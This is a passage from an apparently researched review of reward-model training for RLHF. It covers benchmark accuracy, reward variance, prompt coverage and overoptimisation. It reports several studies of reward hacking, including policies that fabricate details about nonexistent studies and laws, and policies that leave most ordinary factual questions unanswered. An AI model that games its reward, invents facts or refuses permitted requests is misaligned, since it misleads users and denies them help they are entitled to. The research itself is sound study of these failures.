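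Part of the explanation is that much of the benchmark improvement was in safety, where the policy had little room to improve. The smaller reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions rose from 52.2% to 85.9%, which accounts for about 40% of its overall improvement. But the policy already scored 91.8 on safety before this training, and none of the 14 preference datasets that the researchers tried with direct preference optimisation raised that score above 93.4.

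The mixture contained all of UltraFeedback, so it covered the policy's training prompts as well as UltraFeedback alone did. However, three-quarters of its pairs used other prompts, and their labels reflected the preferences of forum voters and crowdworkers as well as AI judges. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy StackExchange pairs harmed the larger reward model.

The policies' averages also differ only slightly. The paper gives two results, 62.2 and 61.7, for what it describes as the same set-up with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model. A gap of 0.6 points between datasets could therefore be chance, though the 6.5-point drop in maths with the larger reward model probably isn't.

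This is decent evidence that a large gain in benchmark accuracy can fail to improve a policy. It is weak evidence about whether breadth prevents reward hacking, because the mixture was over four times as large and the researchers reported final scores without a curve of gold reward against KL.

### Newer reward models

Liu and colleagues report a closer link between benchmark scores and policy results for Skywork-Reward-V2. They used reinforcement learning to train two policies against each of four reward models, and averaged the results over four tests of chat ability. The table also gives each reward model's average over seven benchmarks.

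| Reward model | Benchmark average | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation training only) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| First generation, Llama 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First generation, Gemma 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Reward models with higher benchmark scores produced better policies in both columns. The best policies slightly outperformed the official chat versions of the same models, which averaged 40.2 and 51.2.

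Breadth is only one possible reason for the V2 models' better results. They were also trained on far more data, with 26 million checked pairs against about 80,000 for the first generation, and some of the reward models differ in size and family. The policies' prompts came from the pool that supplied the V2 preference data, which may have favoured the V2 models. Liu and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, combined without checking them, averaged 68.9 on the benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. As in the 2024 experiment, they published no curve that would show when overoptimisation began.

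Training against the oldest reward model raised the Qwen policy's score by 5.9 points and lowered the Llama policy's by 1.6. The reward model's benchmark accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order in which the model ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between their scores.

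Suppose a policy writes response A half the time and response B the other half, and A is better. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.01 and 0. Both rank the pair correctly, but the second produces updates a hundredth as large.

Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would solve the problem if A and B were the only responses. But suppose that model also gives −1 to a page of gibberish that the policy never writes. Its scores then have a wide spread, so the usual rescaling leaves A and B almost tied. This can happen when training pairs mostly contrast excellent responses with terrible ones.

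Razin and colleagues measure the separation by reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of a policy's responses and their mean. They proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the average reward variance for the starting policy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also prevents it from growing quickly. It assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, which real training only approximates.

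A KL penalty makes small gaps an even bigger problem. At the optimum, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of exp(gap/λ), where λ is the penalty coefficient. With λ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01, that factor is only 1.22, so a policy that started out equally likely to write A or B would write A 55% of the time, however long it trained. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking. A reward model can therefore do well in a best-of-N test and still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning.

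Their experiment is the closest available to the controlled comparison, because it changed the source of the responses while keeping the prompts the same. The starting policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. For some prompts, the training pair was two of the policy's own responses, and for the rest it was two responses from UltraFeedback's pool of 17 models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled every pair.

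| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the pool's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model trained only on the pool's responses had the most varied data and the highest accuracy on the pool, but the lowest reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this combination were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. In this case, responses close to the policy's own were more useful for training than varied ones.

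They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The gold reward rose much more slowly with this model than with the less accurate ones. For the first few passes over the prompts, training on some imperfect reward models raised the gold reward more than training on ArmoRM's own scores, although the gold reward from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could eventually fall.

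High variance alone isn't enough to raise the gold reward. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several starting policies, the least accurate reward model always had the highest variance. Training against it raised the proxy reward most, but the gold reward didn't rise with it because of the model's errors. The best reward model differed between policies, which fits the finding of Malik and colleagues that a reward model and policy should share a lineage.

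These results support using a mixture of sources. Raising the share of on-policy prompts from zero to 25% increased accuracy on the policy's responses by 2.9 points and lowered it on the pool's by 0.8. Raising the share from 75% to 100% increased accuracy on the policy's responses by only 0.4 points and reduced it on the pool's by 10.2. A developer with 10,000 pairs could reasonably take between a quarter and three-quarters of them from the current policy and the rest from other models. The right share may differ for a policy stronger than Pythia, whose responses were probably much worse than most of the pool's.

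The developer can also choose prompts for which the policy's possible responses differ in quality. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much the preferences between possible responses vary. Direct preference optimisation on the top 10% of prompts gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset. Selecting prompts this way mainly reduced the number of labels needed rather than improving the policy, and the experiment did not involve training a separate reward model.

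### Prompts that the reward model doesn't cover

Reinforcement learning uses its own set of prompts. These prompts need no labels, so they are cheap to collect, and a developer can easily end up training a policy on requests that the preference data doesn't cover.

Ivison and colleagues tested this by mixing maths and coding prompts from other collections into the UltraFeedback prompts, keeping the total at 60,908. Average results fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. The drop was slightly larger with the two trained on the six-source mixture, even though that mixture included maths solutions and programming answers. A newer policy based on Llama 3 fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below its starting score of 61.3. The Llama 3 result came from one run, which may have gone wrong.

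*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study from the Chinese company ByteDance, added five million new prompts to an existing set of one million. The policy's overall test score was 37.7 with or without the new prompts. With the larger set, the score peaked at about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

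For most tasks, their reward model compared the policy's response with a reference answer, which was either a known correct answer or the best of several responses from the starting model. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, so the policy had apparently surpassed its references on those prompts. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were reward hacking and worse than the references. Hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

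They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, adjusting for differences between subjects, and added these to the original million. With this selection, a policy with about 25 billion parameters kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while one trained on the original prompts levelled off. For a policy with about 150 billion parameters, the selection raised the overall score on a harder test from 34.0 to 35.1. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results.

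The study shows clearly that adding prompts can fail to help when the reward model is unreliable on them. It gives weaker evidence that low scores are the best way to choose prompts. The rule also discards prompts on which the policy really has surpassed the reference, and the researchers didn't compare it with choosing a random 10% of the new prompts. Nor did they try the other obvious remedy of labelling responses to the new prompts and retraining the reward model.

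How long training kept raising scores depended on the source of the reward. Scores on tasks checked by a program rose throughout. Scores on tasks with a known correct answer rose until about step 2,800, and scores on the remaining tasks rose until about step 2,100. Shen and colleagues therefore started training with code and maths and added the other tasks later. A developer can also add many more prompts for program-checked tasks without needing new preference pairs.

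Training on too few prompts can also make the policy generalise worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) repeated a training run on a random 20% of its data with the other settings unchanged. The training reward rose faster, but accuracy on held-out prompts was lower. The developer should therefore drop only prompts on which the reward model fails. Labelling a few hundred pairs of the policy's responses, spread across intents, would show where the reward model fails.

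### The missing experiment

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have varied the diversity of preference data at a fixed size and measured overoptimisation. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in method. Wang, Du and colleagues collected 111,515 preference pairs, with equal shares of responses from Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and trained all their reward models on samples from this pool. Two large reward models supplied the gold reward, and judges from another model family, Gemma 4, agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs.

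The researchers also matched the reward models' accuracy, which helps separate accuracy from resistance to hacking. Their Qwen reward model needed only 3,000 pairs to do as well as a Llama model trained on 20,000. They then trained Qwen and Llama policies against a matched pair of reward models, each 79.8% accurate.

Gold reward levelled off in these runs and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations, probably because of the KL penalty. Someone who recorded only the peak and the fall would conclude that there was almost no overoptimisation. But the proxy reward kept rising, so Wang and colleagues also calculated the share of its gain that the gold reward didn't match:

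1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The controlled comparison should also measure this share, since a policy can learn to exploit a reward model without the policy's average quality falling.

The two reward models had the same accuracy but led to very different kinds of reward hacking. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns on 97% to 100% of test questions, compared with 83% and 95% before training. With the Llama reward model, the rates fell to 17% and 30%. But those policies left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, and usually explained how to look up the answer instead.

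Using responses from three model families prevented neither failure. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, which the researchers say rarely includes questions with false premises or no answer, and this may be partly responsible. The two reward models were also trained on different numbers of pairs, which may explain some of the contrast between them.

A small version of the missing experiment could test the prompt explanation directly. Researchers could replace 2,000 of the Llama reward model's 20,000 pairs with pairs about unanswerable questions and easily answered factual ones, then repeat the policy training. If invented answers and needless refusals both became rarer, the improvement would have to come from what the pairs covered, because the total number of pairs would be the same. Each run would need about 307,000 responses from a model with one or two billion parameters, which a university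 laboratory could run.
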